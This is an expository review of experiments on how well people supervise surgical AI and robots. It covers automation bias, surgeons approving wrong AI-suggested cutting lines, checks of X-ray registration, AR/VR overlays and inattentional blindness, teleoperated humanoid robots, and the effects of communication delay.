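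Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other information shows it is wrong. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* defines it to include both favouring a recommendation despite evidence against it and failing to act because the system raised no alert. Psychologists call these errors of commission and omission. A supervisor of the clipping robot would make an error of commission by approving a clip because the robot had labelled the tube as the cystic duct, even though the picture showed it running on towards the liver. Overlooking a slow bleed because the failure detector gave no alert would be an error of omission.

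In a 1992 flight-simulator experiment, an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire, and 75% of them did so despite what their instruments showed. With a traditional checklist, 25% made the same mistake. Experiments need this kind of comparison to distinguish mistakes caused by misplaced trust in a machine from those people would have made anyway because the task is hard.

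### Sensitivity and specificity

Sensitivity and specificity measure how well a human check works. Sensitivity is the share of the machine's errors that the human catches, and specificity is the share of correct outputs that the human lets through. A safety case requires the miss rate, which is 100% minus the sensitivity.

Sensitivity and specificity mean little on their own. A supervisor who rejected every proposal would have a sensitivity of 100% but never let the robot finish a task, and one who approved every proposal would have a specificity of 100% but catch no errors. Someone who approved 70% of proposals at random would catch 30% of the errors and pass 70% of the correct actions. The two figures add up to 100% for any rate of random approval, so a check is useful to the extent that their sum exceeds 100%. Statisticians call this excess Youden's index. It equals the share of correct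 proposals that people accept minus the share of wrong ones that they accept.

### Nineteen surgeons and the wrong cutting lines

Morais and colleagues published the most direct test on surgeons in *Surgical Endoscopy* in 2026. According to STITCHES's *The surgeon in the loop* (2026), a newsletter summary of the paper, 19 surgeons looked at 20 still frames from robotic gallbladder removals and accepted or rejected lines drawn on the frames to suggest where to cut. The researchers made these mock overlays without AI so that they could control which ones were wrong.

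The surgeons accepted 43 of the 71 wrong lines (60.6%) and 76.9% of the correct ones. Overall, 65.4% of their decisions were right. Together, these figures imply about 160 decisions on correct lines.

| Suggested line | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | about 123 | about 37 | about 160 |
| Wrong | 43 | 28 | 71 |

As a check on the AI, the surgeons had a sensitivity of 39.4% and a specificity of 76.9%. They approved 76.9% of the correct lines and 60.6% of the incorrect ones. The gap of about 16 points measures how well they told right from wrong, on a scale where random approval scores 0 and perfect judgement scores 100. The surgeons looked at the lines and used what they saw, but only a little. The gap is uncertain because there were so few decisions. Treating each decision as independent gives a plausible range of roughly 3 to 29 points, but the true range is wider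 because the same 19 people made all the decisions.

Accepting every suggested line without looking would have been right about 69% of the time, slightly more often than the surgeons were. Their review only reduced the share of wrong lines from about 31% of suggested lines to about 26% of accepted lines.

Overall accuracy is a harsh way to judge them, though, because it counts a needless rejection as heavily as an accepted error. Catching 28 bad lines could easily justify 37 needless rejections, but the problem is that they also accepted 43 bad lines.

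### Deferring to the AI, or failing to see the error

The acceptance rate does not show how many of those 43 decisions came from trust in the AI, because some of the surgeons might have drawn the same unsafe line themselves. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Aubreville, 2026) separates the two explanations by having 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images twice, once alone and once with an AI's estimate in front of them. The study counted automation bias only when an expert who had been right alone switched to the AI's wrong answer. The rate was 7%, and the experts did better overall with the AI than without it.

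The 7% and 60.6% figures are compatible because they measure different things. The 7% measures only the harm caused by the advice itself, while the 60.6% includes every wrong suggestion that a person let through for any reason. The higher figure is the relevant one for supervising a robot, because the patient suffers the same injury whether the supervisor deferred to the robot or could not see the error. The remedy, however, depends on the reason. Teaching people to be sceptical may help those who defer, but those who cannot tell the duct from the artery on the screen need a better image.

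The experts made some of their judgements under time pressure. This did not make these reversals more frequent, but it appeared to make them worse, and it moved the experts' estimates closer to the AI's. A surgeon deciding whether to let a robot's moving jaws close would have less time than a pathologist at a screen.

### Checking whether the scan fits the patient

Checking a scan's registration with the patient's body is the best-studied case of a human approving something that a robot will then act on. Before an operation on the spine or pelvis, the patient has a three-dimensional CT scan. During the operation, the team takes flat X-rays, and software works out what position and angle of the scanned bone would produce them. The software then draws the X-ray that this position should give and lays it over the real one. If the edges match, the operator accepts the registration, and the robot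 uses it to guide a drill or needle.

The check is harder than it looks because a bone a few millimetres closer to the X-ray source casts almost the same shadow, so an error in that direction hardly shows on the image. Automatic checks can fail too. In their 2026 review, Cho and colleagues cite one that failed in more than 6% of cases, even within the narrow application its developers designed it for.

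Sue Min Cho and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University have run a series of experiments on this check. *Visualization in 2D/3D registration matters for assuring technology-assisted image-guided surgery* (Cho, Grupp and colleagues, 2023) compared ways of displaying the two images together. The choice of display affected participants' judgements. Participants could tell larger errors from smaller ones better than chance, but no display made their judgements reliable enough to depend on.

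Cho, Taylor and Unberath (2024), in *Misjudging the Machine*, tracked where people looked during the task. The more often a participant's gaze stopped on a point in the image, the smaller their error in judging the alignment tended to be (regression coefficient −0.219, p = 0.016, reported in the supplement). A system could in principle use this signal to detect when a supervisor had barely looked before approving. However, the link is only a correlation, and the researchers tested more than one measure of gaze, which weakens the evidence from a single low p-value. People who are good at the task may simply look around more, in which case prompting a poor checker to do the same would achieve little.

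### The same check beside a moving robot

*Feeling the Stakes* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested critics' claim that people in such experiments do not try as hard in an office as they would in an operating room. All 21 volunteers, recruited from a university, trained in an office and were then randomly assigned to either the office or a mock operating room. Everyone judged six alignments of one vertebra, as if for a procedure in which a needle must enter the bone at the right place. In the mock operating room, accepting an alignment made a robot arm perform a needle insertion with a wire on a draped model. In the office, it produced a message on the screen.

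| | Mock operating room | Office | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 73% | 70% | No |
| Sensitivity | 70% | 57% | No |
| Specificity | 77% | 83% | No |
| Average clicks | 11.0 | 5.5 | Yes |
| Felt need to be careful (out of 5) | 4.56 | 4.00 | Yes |
| Felt impact of the decision (out of 5) | 4.33 | 3.00 | Yes |
| Confidence (out of 5) | 3.48 | 3.33 | No |
| Rise in workload score since training | 16.6 | 7.6 | Yes |

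The people beside the robot took the task more seriously and worked harder at it. They clicked twice as much to call up the overlay. Their accuracy was three points higher, which could easily be chance.

The study could have missed an effect of realism on accuracy. Each group had only nine people, and their scores varied so much that only a difference of around 20 points or more would have had a good chance of reaching statistical significance. After the random assignment, the researchers also excluded three volunteers whose answers about whether they had been in a simulated operating room did not fit their group. Excluding people because of how they experienced their assigned condition makes the two groups less comparable and may exaggerate the difference in how high the stakes felt.

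The paper does not specify whether sensitivity is the rate of rejecting bad alignments or of accepting good ones. In the first case, participants accepted 30% of bad alignments in the mock operating room and 43% in the office. In the second, they accepted 23% and 17% of bad alignments, respectively. Either way, they accepted at least 17% of bad alignments, even though they were conscientious and had no other task.

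### A second opinion, with and without reasons

If people cannot check the alignment reliably, another AI might help them. Cho, Do and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI for Collaborative Assessment of 2D/3D Registration Quality*, trained a network to compare the real X-ray with the computed one and classify the alignment as good if its average error was below 2 mm. The images came from five pelvises, and the researchers always tested the network on a pelvis excluded from its training data.

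They also added two kinds of explanation to the network's verdict. One was a heat map showing which parts of the X-ray had most influenced the verdict. The other was a statement of whether the verdict was certain, based on a method called conformal prediction. The researchers used cases with known answers to set a threshold, so that the answers the method keeps include the correct one about 90% of the time. If the method keeps only "accept" or only "reject", it classes the verdict as certain. If it keeps both, the operator is told that the verdict is uncertain.

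Five people with engineering backgrounds each judged 12 cases under each condition. The researchers chose equal numbers of cases in which the network had correctly accepted, correctly rejected, wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected an alignment. They then weighted the results by how often each outcome occurred in the full set of images.

| What the network did | Share of all cases |
|---|---|
| Rejected a bad alignment | 53.4% |
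| Accepted a good alignment | 22.6% |
| Accepted a bad alignment | 18.8% |
| Rejected a good alignment | 5.1% |

On this weighting, participants working alone were right in 54.7% of cases. They were right in 71% when they saw the network's verdict and 68.1% when they also saw its explanations, both below the 76% the network achieved alone. Participants did well when the network was right but often failed to overrule it when it was wrong.

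The explanations made people rate the AI as more trustworthy and more helpful. They helped a little with some of the network's errors, but total accuracy was no better. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that a robot which explains itself will be easier to supervise, because greater trust without better judgement is undesirable. However, the study is too small to show that explanations do harm. With five participants, each of the four situations probably rests on about 15 judgements per condition. One changed answer among the correctly rejected cases would move the weighted accuracy by about 3.6 points, more than the 2.9-point difference between the two conditions.

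Accuracy can also be misleading with these weights, because about 72% of the alignments were bad. Somebody who rejected everything would have scored 72%, ahead of both groups that had the AI's help, but no robot would ever have drilled. The network's accuracy was 76%, yet about 45% of the alignments it accepted were bad, so an operator who took its "accept" as permission to drill would often have drilled with a bad alignment.

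### Experience, training and other remedies

The best-known experiment on automation bias in radiology is a 2023 mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues, one of nine studies central to Sánchez's review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026). Radiologists scored mammograms for signs of cancer using suggestions they believed came from an AI, some of which the researchers had made wrong. The least experienced readers scored 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

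Experience clearly helped, but even the most experienced readers gave the wrong score more than half the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong. The drop in accuracy somewhat overstates the harm, because the baseline is accuracy with correct suggestions, which presumably helped readers, rather than accuracy with no suggestions.

Later work partly agrees on the role of experience. In Aubreville's experiment, pathologists with more professional experience and more belief in their own ability depended less on the AI. But those who felt more confident while using it relied on it more, so a supervisor's confidence is no sign that they are checking properly. A medical qualification alone may not be enough to catch an AI's mistakes. The news outlet DHInsights describes experiments in which doctors did not notice that an AI was wrong about a treatment, even when they saw that patients who received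 it healed no more often than those who did not. The doctors did about as badly as lay people had in an earlier study. Skill at the particular judgement does seem to help, which for someone supervising a robot surgeon means having done the operation often.

Training people about AI has not been enough either. Sánchez describes a trial in which a model's wrong advice still misled doctors who had taken a course in AI literacy. All the doctors had taken the course, so the trial cannot show whether it reduced their errors. He adds that attempts to train clinicians out of biased thinking have had inconsistent results, partly because many diagnostic errors come from missing knowledge.

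A more promising idea is to make the human decide first. Sánchez proposes an untested framework called calibrated reliance, in which clinicians form their own view before they see the machine's output, treat that output as one piece of evidence and investigate any disagreement. For the clipping robot, the supervisor could mark on the screen where the clip should go before the robot revealed its own choice, and the software could stop if the two were far apart. This would take time at every step, but some of it could be done while SRT-H is already paused for someone to load a new clip. The comparison would not catch errors that arise while the arm is moving.

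Showing people a trustworthy answer afterwards exposes mistakes they missed. *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* describes a study in which surgeons rated five language models' answers to 15 complex heart-surgery cases, then saw an expert's answer and could revise their ratings. They changed 7.57% of ratings from favourable to unfavourable and only 2.59% from unfavourable to favourable. The surgeons had initially overrated reasoning that was plausible but wrong. Supervisors in an operating room have no expert answer to compare with unless a second surgeon gives one, but hospitals could use this method in training to show them which errors they tend to accept.

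### How far the experiments apply to a robot at work

Most of these experiments used still pictures. A surgeon watching live video can follow a tube to see where it leads or ask for the tissue to be pulled aside, and would probably catch some errors that can't be seen in a single frame. This is a strong reason not to treat 60.6% as the miss rate for a real operation. The objection is weaker when the robot stops and asks for permission, because the supervisor is then looking at a nearly still picture.

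The surgical and mammography experiments used an invented AI, so the researchers chose how obvious its errors were, and the acceptance rate depends partly on that choice. A real system's mistakes might be easier or harder to spot. In the registration experiment, participants also often failed to overrule a real network that made its own errors, so the effect does not depend on errors being planted, although its size may.

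Errors were also far more common in the experiments than any hospital would tolerate. Nearly a third of the cutting lines were wrong, as were half of the network's assessments in the cases that the engineers judged. Such frequent errors probably make the results too optimistic, if they affect them at all, because they give people a reason to stay alert. A supervisor who has watched a robot place 500 clips correctly has good reason to expect the next one to be correct too. None of the experiments described here ran long enough to measure this effect.

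The choice of subjects weakens some results more than others. The volunteers in the mock operating room were about 24 years old on average, and the people who tested the explanations were engineers. Surgeons who look at X-rays every day might judge an alignment much better, so the accuracy figures should not be applied to them. Cho and colleagues defend using engineers by arguing that company representatives may end up doing this check in practice. The subjects in the cutting-line and mammography experiments were the specialists who would do the real work, and those experiments had some of the worst failures to reject bad advice.

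The samples, 19 surgeons in one study and five engineers in another, are too small to give the exact percentages much weight. But the studies are good evidence that a competent person can look directly at a machine's error and approve it, and that this happens often enough that manufacturers have to measure it.

### When people do better with AI

Larger and better trials show that people often perform better with AI than without it. Sánchez reports that in a Swedish breast-screening trial of 105,934 participants, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard system in which two radiologists read each image. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, and AI support reduced the reading workload by 44%. In a colonoscopy trial of 685 patients, software that pointed out possible growths raised the share of patients in whom doctors found a growth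 from 40.4% to 54.8%.

Surgeons benefit as well. In *Artificial intelligence–based anatomical recognition improves surgeon decision-making during robotic gastrectomy*, surgeons chose where to cut during robotic stomach surgery, with or without software that recognised the anatomy, and three experts rated the surgeons' lines. The odds of an unsafe line were a quarter as high with the software, so if 20 lines in 100 were unsafe without it, about six would be unsafe with it. In a pilot study on gallbladder removal, *An artificial intelligence-based navigation system for enhancing anatomical recognition and safety*, trainees with AI help picked safer points at which to begin dissecting. Unaided humans are not a very high standard for comparison. Without the AI, trainees who had typically taken part in more than 60 of these operations identified the gallbladder's surface with an accuracy of only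 62%.

These gains are compatible with strong automation bias. Suppose that people are right 70% of the time alone, 90% of the time when an AI gives them correct advice and 20% of the time when its advice is wrong. An AI that is right in 95% of cases would raise their overall accuracy to 86.5%, and any AI that is right more than about 71% of the time would raise it above 70%. But in the 5% of cases where the AI failed, their accuracy would fall from 70% to 20%. Average accuracy is a reasonable measure for a screening programme, but a supervisor contributes to safety almost entirely in the cases where the AI fails, and an improvement in the average is very little evidence of how well people handle those cases.

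Adding a human does not necessarily improve on the machine's performance. In a randomised trial of diagnostic reasoning that Sánchez describes, doctors with access to GPT-4, an older language model, scored 76% and those without it 74%, while the model alone scored 92%. The engineers checking X-rays also did worse than their AI. People lose accuracy by rejecting correct output as well as by accepting errors. In surgery, rejecting correct output would mean interrupting a robot that was doing well.

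The kind of help the AI gives may also affect whether surgeons catch its mistakes. The stomach-surgery software showed surgeons the anatomy and left them to choose the cut, so they had to judge for themselves. Morais and colleagues showed surgeons a finished line that they only had to approve. The two experiments also differed in how often the AI was wrong, so they cannot prove that showing anatomy is safer than proposing a cut. But a robot that works under supervision has to propose the cut, which puts its supervisor in the same position as the surgeons in the Morais experiment, who accepted 43 wrong lines out of 71.

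## Experiments with remote video, augmented reality and virtual reality

The surgeons who approved 43 wrong cutting lines had only a picture to judge from. A supervisor watching a robot through a camera is in much the same position, and engineers have tried to improve the picture with stereo video, overlaid graphics and headsets. Nearly all their experiments concern teleoperated robots or graphics that guide a surgeon's own hands, so they are better evidence of what people perceive through a display than of how well anyone would supervise an autonomous robot with it.

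### What the camera leaves out

A surgeon who presses an instrument against tissue by hand feels the tissue resist and eases off. *Surgi-HDTMR* (Ping, Wen and colleagues, 2026) warns that without this feedback, a mistake may go unnoticed until it affects the patient. The supervisor of an autonomous robot isn't holding the controls, so even a robot with force sensors would have to present the force as a number, a colour or a sound.

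An endoscope also shows only the tissue in front of its lens. The robot's arms, which caused the trouble with the fourth rabbit, are out of view, and so is the rest of the room. Someone at the bedside can hear the tone of the oxygen monitor fall, see blood collecting in the suction bottle and notice that the anaesthetist has started to hurry. A supervisor elsewhere learns this only through another camera, a microphone or a colleague who mentions it.

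On a flat monitor, the viewer has to judge a tool's distance from the tissue by shadows, overlap and movement. A surgeon operating through that monitor can check the guess by nudging the instrument, but a supervisor can't. Stereo video restores much of the missing depth and adds little error, but it shows only surfaces in the camera's view, so an artery hidden behind fat stays invisible. Graphics drawn from a scan can show the artery, though sometimes in the wrong place.

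### How an overlay is anchored

Surgeons using an ordinary navigation monitor look away from the patient and mentally map the plan onto the body. *AR Surgical Navigation With Surface Tracing* (Fischer, Potts and colleagues, 2025) points out that an AR overlay removes that step but leaves depth ambiguous.

*Registration Sanity Check for AR-guided Surgical Interventions* (Condino, Cutolo and colleagues, 2023) describes how a headset keeps its graphics aligned with the patient during surgery to cut and reposition the upper jaw. Engineers use a CT scan to design a splint that fits the patient's teeth and holds three small spheres at known positions relative to the teeth and the planned cut. During the operation, two cameras on the headset locate the spheres. The software calculates the shift and rotation that align the spheres' positions in the scan with their positions in the room, applies them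 to the planned cut, and draws the result over the camera picture. In a trial on seven patients, an average of 86% of the cut's length was within 0.5 mm of the plan.

This works only if the splint sits where its designers intended. If it is crooked, the cameras can still find all three spheres and the software can still calculate a good fit to their positions, but it will draw the cut in the wrong place. The lines will look as sharp and follow the patient's head as smoothly as before.

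As with X-rays, errors in depth are especially hard to see. Suppose the camera is 400 mm from the teeth. Moving the overlay 1.5 mm sideways produces a visible 1.5 mm gap. Moving it 1.5 mm further away shrinks it by less than 0.4%, so an outline 20 mm from the centre of the view would shift by less than 0.1 mm.

The traditional check is to touch a recognisable point on the patient with a tracked pointer and see how far the pointer appears from that point on the screen. Detecting a rotation takes at least three points not in a line. According to Condino and colleagues, surgeons usually check one point, once, although the patient or the markers may move later. An overlay allows a quicker check if people can see when the graphics don't match the anatomy, because the surgeon can compare the two at any time.

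### Whether people notice a misplaced overlay

To measure this, Condino and colleagues took images from a real jaw operation in which the overlay fitted well, and moved the graphics by known amounts. They showed 114 images to 36 people, 12 doctors and 24 engineers or physicists, who judged whether each overlay was in the right place. In 72 images, the graphics were off by 1 or 1.5 mm, or rotated enough to shift their edges as far. The other 42 had an added error of 0.5 mm or none, which the researchers considered acceptable.

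The result depended on what the overlay showed. With graphics of the patient's orthodontic brackets, the median sensitivity was 79.2% and the median specificity 57.1%. With solid models of the front teeth, they were 60.4% and 64.3%. These figures give a Youden's index of roughly 36 points for the brackets and 25 for the teeth, where random approval scores 0. Condino and colleagues suspect that the solid models hid errors by covering the real teeth, which people needed to see for the comparison. A realistic, solid overlay may therefore be harder to check than a sparse one.

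Participants had the most trouble with shifts in depth and with a tilt of the jaw up or down, for which the median sensitivity was only 50%. Experience with AR made no measurable difference. Condino and colleagues recommend that surgeons rule out such a tilt mainly by feeling whether the splint has engaged with the teeth. A remote supervisor cannot feel this, so somebody at the bedside would have to check.

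A surgeon wearing a headset can look from another angle when in doubt, which still images don't allow, but the judgement was not easy in *The impact of visualization paradigms on the detectability of spatial misalignment* (Gu, Martin-Gomez and colleagues, 2022). Twelve people wearing a HoloLens 2, a headset with transparent lenses, each accepted or rejected 36 placements of a virtual shoulder socket on a model shoulder. They were right in 252 of 432 judgements (58.33%). The socket appeared as a wireframe, a silhouette or a heat map whose colours represented the remaining registration error. People did significantly better than chance with the heat map, but only one of the 12 liked it best, while six preferred the wireframe. Hospitals that choose a display by asking surgeons which they like could therefore pick one that makes errors harder to detect.

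The obvious way to reduce errors in judging depth is to add a second viewpoint. Fotouhi, Song and colleagues (2019) tried this in *Reflective-AR Display* for positioning a robot's arm before an operation. Safety rules prevent the arm from moving itself into place, so a staff member wearing a headset moves each joint until the real arm lines up with a virtual one. The researchers added floating "mirrors" that show both arms from other angles.

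The wearer first has to line up a virtual arm with the real one so that the headset can draw later positions correctly. Four people did this repeatedly, and the mirrors reduced their average error from 30.2 to 16.5 mm. Eight people then set the joints for a simulated operation. Their median error per joint was 50.6° when they followed a picture on a monitor, 5.9° with an overlay aligned without the mirrors and 4.9° with one aligned using them. The overlay clearly helped, but the further improvement with the mirrors could easily be chance (p = 0.54). An error of 16.5 mm may be acceptable for an arm outside the body, but many of the structures a surgeon has to avoid inside the body are smaller than that.

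### What people miss while they look at the overlay

The systematic review *Utility of optical see-through head mounted displays in augmented reality-assisted surgery* notes that an overlay can distract people from real events even when its registration is perfect. Psychologists call failing to notice something in plain view because one's attention is on something else inattentional blindness. *Inattentional Blindness with Augmented Reality HUDS* (2025) describes an early NASA test in which two of eight pilots using a head-up display, which projects flight data onto the view ahead, did not see an aircraft taxiing onto the runway. A later simulator experiment with more statistical power found that pilots reacted more slowly to an unexpected aircraft when the data were in the head-up position.

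*Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) covers four experiments on AR in surgery, found in a literature search in October 2022. In two of them, Dixon and colleagues had ear, nose and throat surgeons and trainees steer an endoscope through a model head containing a loose screw and an out-of-place optic nerve. In the third, Marcus and colleagues asked medical students and junior doctors to find a bulging brain artery in a model that also contained a surgical clip. In the fourth, 73 surgeons and surgical residents watched a video of an operation in which a swab and a suture had been left in view.

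| Experiment | Unexpected object | Noticed with no guidance | Noticed with guidance on a separate screen | Noticed with an overlay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dixon, 2013 | Screw | 7 of 17 | Not tested | 1 of 15 |
| | Optic nerve | 7 of 17 | Not tested | 0 of 15 |
| Dixon, 2014 | Screw | Not tested | 15 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| | Optic nerve | Not tested | 0 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Marcus, 2015 | Clip | 9 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 10 of 30 |
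| Surgical video, 2015 | Swab at the edge | 7 of 24 | Not tested | 12 of 49 |
| | Suture in the centre | 22 of 24 | Not tested | 44 of 49 |

In the 2013 experiment, 12 of the 17 people with an ordinary view noticed at least one of the two objects, compared with 1 of the 15 who had the overlay. This difference is too large to be due to chance. However, the overlay group steered the endoscope more accurately, so the overlay would have seemed like an improvement if the experiment had measured only steering.

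Even these figures may overstate how much the participants noticed. Only four of the 32 people in that experiment mentioned anything unusual when the researchers asked an open question. The others who noticed something reported it only in answer to more specific questions, such as whether they had seen a screw. Nobody will ask a supervisor such questions during an operation.

The review of see-through headsets suggests putting the guidance beside the surgical view instead of on top of it, but the evidence is mixed. More people noticed the screw in Dixon's second experiment when the guidance was on a separate monitor, but in Marcus's experiment a separate screen was little better than an overlay. Following guidance may take up attention wherever it appears.

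The surgical video is the closest of the four to supervision, because the participants watched instruments that somebody else was moving. The overlay made no clear difference to what they noticed, but a second task did. Of those who only watched, 16 of 34 noticed the swab at the edge of the picture, compared with 3 of 39 who also counted the movements of two instruments. Both groups noticed the suture in the centre about equally often. A supervisor also has to follow the instruments, which apparently leaves little attention for a bleed at the edge of the view.

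Hults and colleagues doubt whether all of these were tests of inattentional blindness. Once a person has noticed one odd object, they may start looking for others, so only the first is truly unexpected. The published results do not report the first and second objects separately. The groups were also small. These doubts matter more for psychology than for patient safety, because a missed swab is just as dangerous whatever the reason the surgeon missed it.

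### Previews and digital copies

VR and mixed reality can also let the supervisor preview the robot's movements. The preview would use a digital twin, a three-dimensional computer model of the patient and the robot that software updates to match the real ones. To preview the placement of a clip, the software would build the twin from scans and camera images, align it with the patient, and move a virtual clip applier along the robot's planned path. Wearing a headset, the supervisor could walk around the scene, look behind the duct, and approve or reject the path before the real arm moved.

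Previewing the robot's path would let the supervisor approve some movements in advance instead of monitoring them as they happen, which allows more time. This suits a robot that follows a finished plan, such as one that mills bone. SRT-H generates only about two seconds of movement at a time, so a longer preview would have to predict how the tissue will respond and what the policy will do next. Zbinden and colleagues trained a simulator to make such predictions, but without examples of gallbladder failures, so it could miss the badly applied clips that a preview should reveal.

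Fotouhi and colleagues tested something close to a preview that showed where the arm should end up but not how it would get there. Even a still picture like this could have helped with the fourth rabbit by showing the surgeon, before the policy took control, that the left arm was in an awkward position.

Digital copies have had more testing as aids to teleoperation. Ping and colleagues built a training system for microsurgery in which the user controls two tiny robotic manipulators by hand. A headset shows a digital copy of the scene aligned with a printed model of the brain, and the hand controllers push back when a tool enters the tissue. The system calculates this force from the copy rather than measuring it at the tip of the tool. In the main part of the formula, a tool *d* millimetres below the surface produces a force of (0.5 + 0.3*d*)*d* newtons, which is 0.8 N at 1 mm and 2.2 N at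 2 mm. This works well in training because the printed brain has a known shape. In a patient, a copy that placed the surface 1 mm too deep would let the tool sink 1 mm into real tissue before the surgeon felt anything. The simulated touch would have the same registration error as the picture, so the surgeon could not detect the error by comparing them.

Eight people from medical schools used the system to trace a groove on the brain's surface with a needle, and to cut around a tumour with one hand while holding it steady with the other. They repeated both tasks with only flat microscope images on a monitor. With the full system, the tools spent less time in potentially harmful contact with the tissue in both tasks (p = 0.028 for each). Punctures were less frequent in the tracing task (p = 0.027) but not in the tumour task (p = 0.680). People also finished faster, although their tools travelled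 about the same distance.

These results are less certain than they look. The published test statistics match six pairs of results, not eight, with contact time falling in all six. The p-values also appear to be uncorrected, although the researchers planned to adjust them for testing two tasks. With that adjustment, both p-values for contact time would be about 0.056, above the usual limit of 0.05. The headset and force feedback were tested together, so the results don't show which of them helped. This matters for supervision because a supervisor could wear the headset but would have no controllers to provide force feedback.

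### Humanoid robots controlled through a headset

Two studies in 2026 tested headset control during whole procedures. In both, a human teleoperated the Unitree G1, a small general-purpose humanoid robot.

In *Humanoid Robots as First Assistants in Endoscopic Surgery* (Cho, Mangulabnan and colleagues, 2026), a humanoid robot held the endoscope while a surgeon opened a cadaver's sphenoid sinus, an air-filled cavity deep behind the nose. A researcher wearing a Meta Quest 3 headset moved the robot's arm with handheld controllers. The headset showed the endoscope video on a virtual screen within a live view of the room, which a fully enclosed headset would block. For a distant supervisor, however, the live view would show only their own room.

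The surgeon completed the procedure, and the picture stayed steady throughout. However, the robot sometimes pressed too hard on the surrounding tissue, which the surgeon noticed from distortions in the image. The operator had no touch feedback and may also have lacked practice, and the study could not separate the two causes. The robot also held the endoscope in the middle of the narrow passage, where it got in the way of the surgeon's instruments. The surgeon and the operator had to agree on how to give directions relative to the patient before they could work together. When asked about safety, the surgeon wanted a warning before any fault and, above all, "an elegant way to abort the operation". If the robot simply stopped, the endoscope would remain inside the nose and obstruct the surgeon.

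*In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (Liang, Thareja and colleagues, 2026) describes using teleoperated humanoid robots to remove the gallbladders of two live pigs. The study appeared in the 8 July issue of *Nature*, according to UC San Diego's *Surgeons Use Teleoperated Humanoid Robots to Perform Live Surgery*. The surgeon wore a stereo headset showing the endoscope picture and moved the robot's instruments with two hand controllers. The console stood beside the operating table, according to The Next Web's *Humanoid robots just removed organs from live animals for the first time*, so the study did not test surgery at a distance.

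| | First pig | Second pig |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeon's time at the controls | 56 min 15 s | 31 min 59 s |
| Recalibrations or repositionings of the robot | 8 | 4 |
| Pauses of more than 3 minutes | 2 | 3 |
| Pauses of less than 1 minute | 7 | 4 |

Much of this interruption came from a registration problem. An instrument in keyhole surgery has to pivot around the point where it enters the body. Purpose-built surgical robots hold that point mechanically, but the humanoid's software had to locate it from printed markers and keep the instrument pivoting around it. The pig's breathing and small shifts in the robot's base moved the entry points relative to the robot, and when the drift grew too large, the team stopped to recalibrate.

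People at the table also did much of the work. An experienced assistant handled the camera, held tissue aside and cleaned the lens, except for a short period in the first operation when a second humanoid took over some of these jobs. No clip applier was compatible with the robot, so the team at the bedside clipped the duct and closed off the artery by hand, using ordinary keyhole instruments. This is the step that most needs checking in a gallbladder operation. The second pig had a minor bile leak and some bleeding from the liver, which the team controlled. Neither operation had to switch to conventional surgery.

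The robot's hand moved about 156 ms after the surgeon's, slightly longer than the 150 ms that Liang and colleagues cite as desirable. This figure excludes the time the picture took to come back, so the full round-trip delay was longer. In bench tests, the instrument stayed within about 1.3 mm of a straight line but strayed by about 10 mm on a circle 80 mm across. When 13 surgeons moved pegs on a training board, they took an average of 118 seconds with a da Vinci, a purpose-built robot, 560 with the humanoid and 878 with handheld instruments. The instruments, controls and arms differed as well as the displays, so the comparison does not show whether the headset helped.

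### Displays for supervising an autonomous robot

No one in these AR and VR experiments supervised an autonomous surgical robot. People used the displays to move instruments or arms themselves, judge an alignment or watch a recording. The mock operating room experiment came closest, because accepting an X-ray overlay made a robot arm insert a needle. It tested approval, but not whether people could monitor or stop the arm.

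Good results in teleoperation do not show that a display is adequate for supervision, because surgeons at the controls can detect display errors through their own movements. If the picture is misaligned or the depth is wrong, the instrument does not go where the surgeon expected, and the surgeon can correct it without knowing the cause. A supervisor has made no movement to compare with the picture. The supervisor also needs to be shown what a surgeon at the controls already knows, such as which tube the robot is aiming for and what it will do next.

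Ping, Liang and their colleagues recorded the usual measures of speed, accuracy, collisions and workload, which are sensible for someone operating but not enough to evaluate a supervisor's display. That requires measuring how many of the robot's errors people catch with the display, how quickly they react and how often they stop the robot unnecessarily. A line showing the robot's intended path might make it easier to spot a clip applier heading for the wrong tube but harder to spot a bleed elsewhere, so an experiment would have to test both situations.

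## Experiments on delay and taking back control

When a supervisor sees the clip applier heading for the wrong tube, the arm keeps moving until the supervisor's stop command reaches it. Engineers have studied communication delay thoroughly, but almost always with teleoperated robots. Most of what is known about taking back control comes from driving simulators. No published experiment appears to have measured how quickly or how well surgeons take over from an autonomous surgical robot.

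### How far the robot moves before it stops

The picture of an error takes time to reach a distant supervisor, and the command to stop takes time to travel back. Together these make up the round-trip delay. In between, the supervisor has to recognise the error and decide to act, and afterwards the arm needs a moment to brake. For a tool moving at a steady speed:

distance moved = tool speed × (round-trip delay + human time + braking time)

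This slightly overstates the distance, because the arm slows down while it brakes. Suppose the tool moves at 5 mm per second, the human takes 1 second and braking takes 0.1 second. With a delay of 50 ms, the tool travels about 5.8 mm after the error. With a delay of 378 ms, the longest in recent experiments in Chicago, it travels about 7.4 mm.

The extra 1.6 mm from the slower link could matter beside a bile duct, but in both cases the robot moves 5 mm during the one second the supervisor takes to respond. Waiting another second to see whether the robot will correct itself adds another 5 mm, about three times as much as the slower link adds.

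Slowing the robot down reduces how far the tool travels before the supervisor can react. To keep that distance under 2 mm, the tool could move at up to 1.7 mm per second with the short delay and 1.4 mm per second with the long one. But speed limits do little for an act such as closing a clip, which can be over before anyone reacts, so the robot has to pause beforehand and wait for approval. The tool stays still while the supervisor decides, and a slow link adds only a fraction of a second to the wait.

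### Delay when a surgeon holds the controls

Delay causes a different problem in teleoperation, where the surgeon moves a hand, sees no response, moves further and overshoots. *Feasibility of long-range telesurgical robotic radical gastrectomy in a live porcine model* describes how movement towards a target stays steady with small delays but starts to oscillate as the delay grows, so the task takes longer. Surgeons can compensate by slowing down or pausing until the picture catches up, because the robot slows or stops with them. An autonomous robot sets its own pace, so its supervisor can't compensate in this way.

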